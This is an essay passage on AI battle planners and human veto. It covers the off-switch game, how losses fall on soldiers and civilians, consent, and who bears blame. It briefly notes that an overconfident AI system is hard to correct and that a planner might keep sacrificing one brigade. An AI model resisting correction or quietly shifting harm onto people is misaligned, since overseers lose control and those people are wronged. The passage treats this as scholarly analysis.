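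The off-switch game assumes that the human knows the value of the action and the robot does not, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains. That assumption fits a superhuman planner badly. The planner usually knows more about whether a ridge is worth losing, while the commander knows more about how much a port is worth. A veto is therefore likely to add most when they disagree about aims and acceptable losses, and least when they disagree about whether a manoeuvre will work.

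The planner's confidence also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a system that is too sure of its own estimates will be hard to correct, and one that is too unsure will be ineffective. They modelled a single decision and left sequences of decisions for later work. A real campaign involves many decisions, and a veto that helps before a river crossing could be disastrous in the middle of it.

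### Who bears the loss

The calculations so far use only total losses, which leaves out how the risk is divided among soldiers. Simpson points out that a surprising plan nearly always moves risk from some soldiers to others, perhaps without their knowing. Suppose the staff's plan would probably lead to 300 deaths, spread evenly over three brigades, while the planner's would probably lead to 200, with 180 of them in one brigade. The planner's plan would save 100 lives overall but raise the expected deaths in that brigade from 100 to 180.

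That can be justified, and most commanders would probably choose the second plan. The choice becomes harder to defend if the planner picks the same brigade every time because that brigade is the most expendable. A planner will ignore this unfairness unless someone includes fairness in its aim.

Simpson is stricter about civilians. Writing about autonomous weapons, he argues that an army may not protect its own soldiers by shifting risk onto people who are not liable to attack. He says civilians should face less risk than they would from an army without such weapons, and as little as the technology allows. There seems to be no reason to hold a planner to a lower standard.

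A patient who wants to understand a treatment can refuse an AI system's recommendation and accept a worse chance of recovery. Armies lack this protection. Soldiers agree to serious risk when they join, at least in a professional army, but nobody asks them again before each operation. Simpson concludes that a commander isn't free to accept worse results for the sake of an explanation, because other people would suffer the consequences.

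The lack of consent can also support the opposite conclusion. Superiors have a duty not to expose their soldiers to more risk than the campaign needs. If no human can say what a brigade's destruction is for, it is hard to see how anyone could check that it was needed.

Soldiers have often died for reasons they were never told, as the Black Watch may have at Verrières Ridge. People could ask their corps commander afterwards why he ordered the attack, but if an opaque planner had devised it, there might be nobody to ask.

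A commander could still give a different kind of reason, which is that in many exercises, forces that accepted this planner's sacrifices lost fewer people and won more often. Doctors prescribe some drugs on similar grounds, without knowing exactly how they work. This seems a good enough reason if the record includes sacrifices like this one and the planner stated beforehand what the loss should achieve. Without either, the commander is asking soldiers to die because of the planner's general reputation.

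Simpson thinks a commander who used an approved system as directed should not take the blame if the plan fails. Responsibility would fall mainly on the institutions that authorise and regulate the system, and in some cases nobody would be blameworthy. The commander would also lose the credit for victories, and Simpson expects this "post-heroic era of warfare" to be a profound shock to armies.

The risk of blame would also affect the decision to stop. If there is a 57% chance that the plan is faulty, the commander should call the operation off, even though the plan will have been sound in 43% of such cases. A commander who stops has overruled an approved system and may have to answer personally for every sound plan abandoned, while one who continues has only followed the system. Many commanders will therefore continue unless the army protects those who stop for good reasons as well as it protects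 those who comply.
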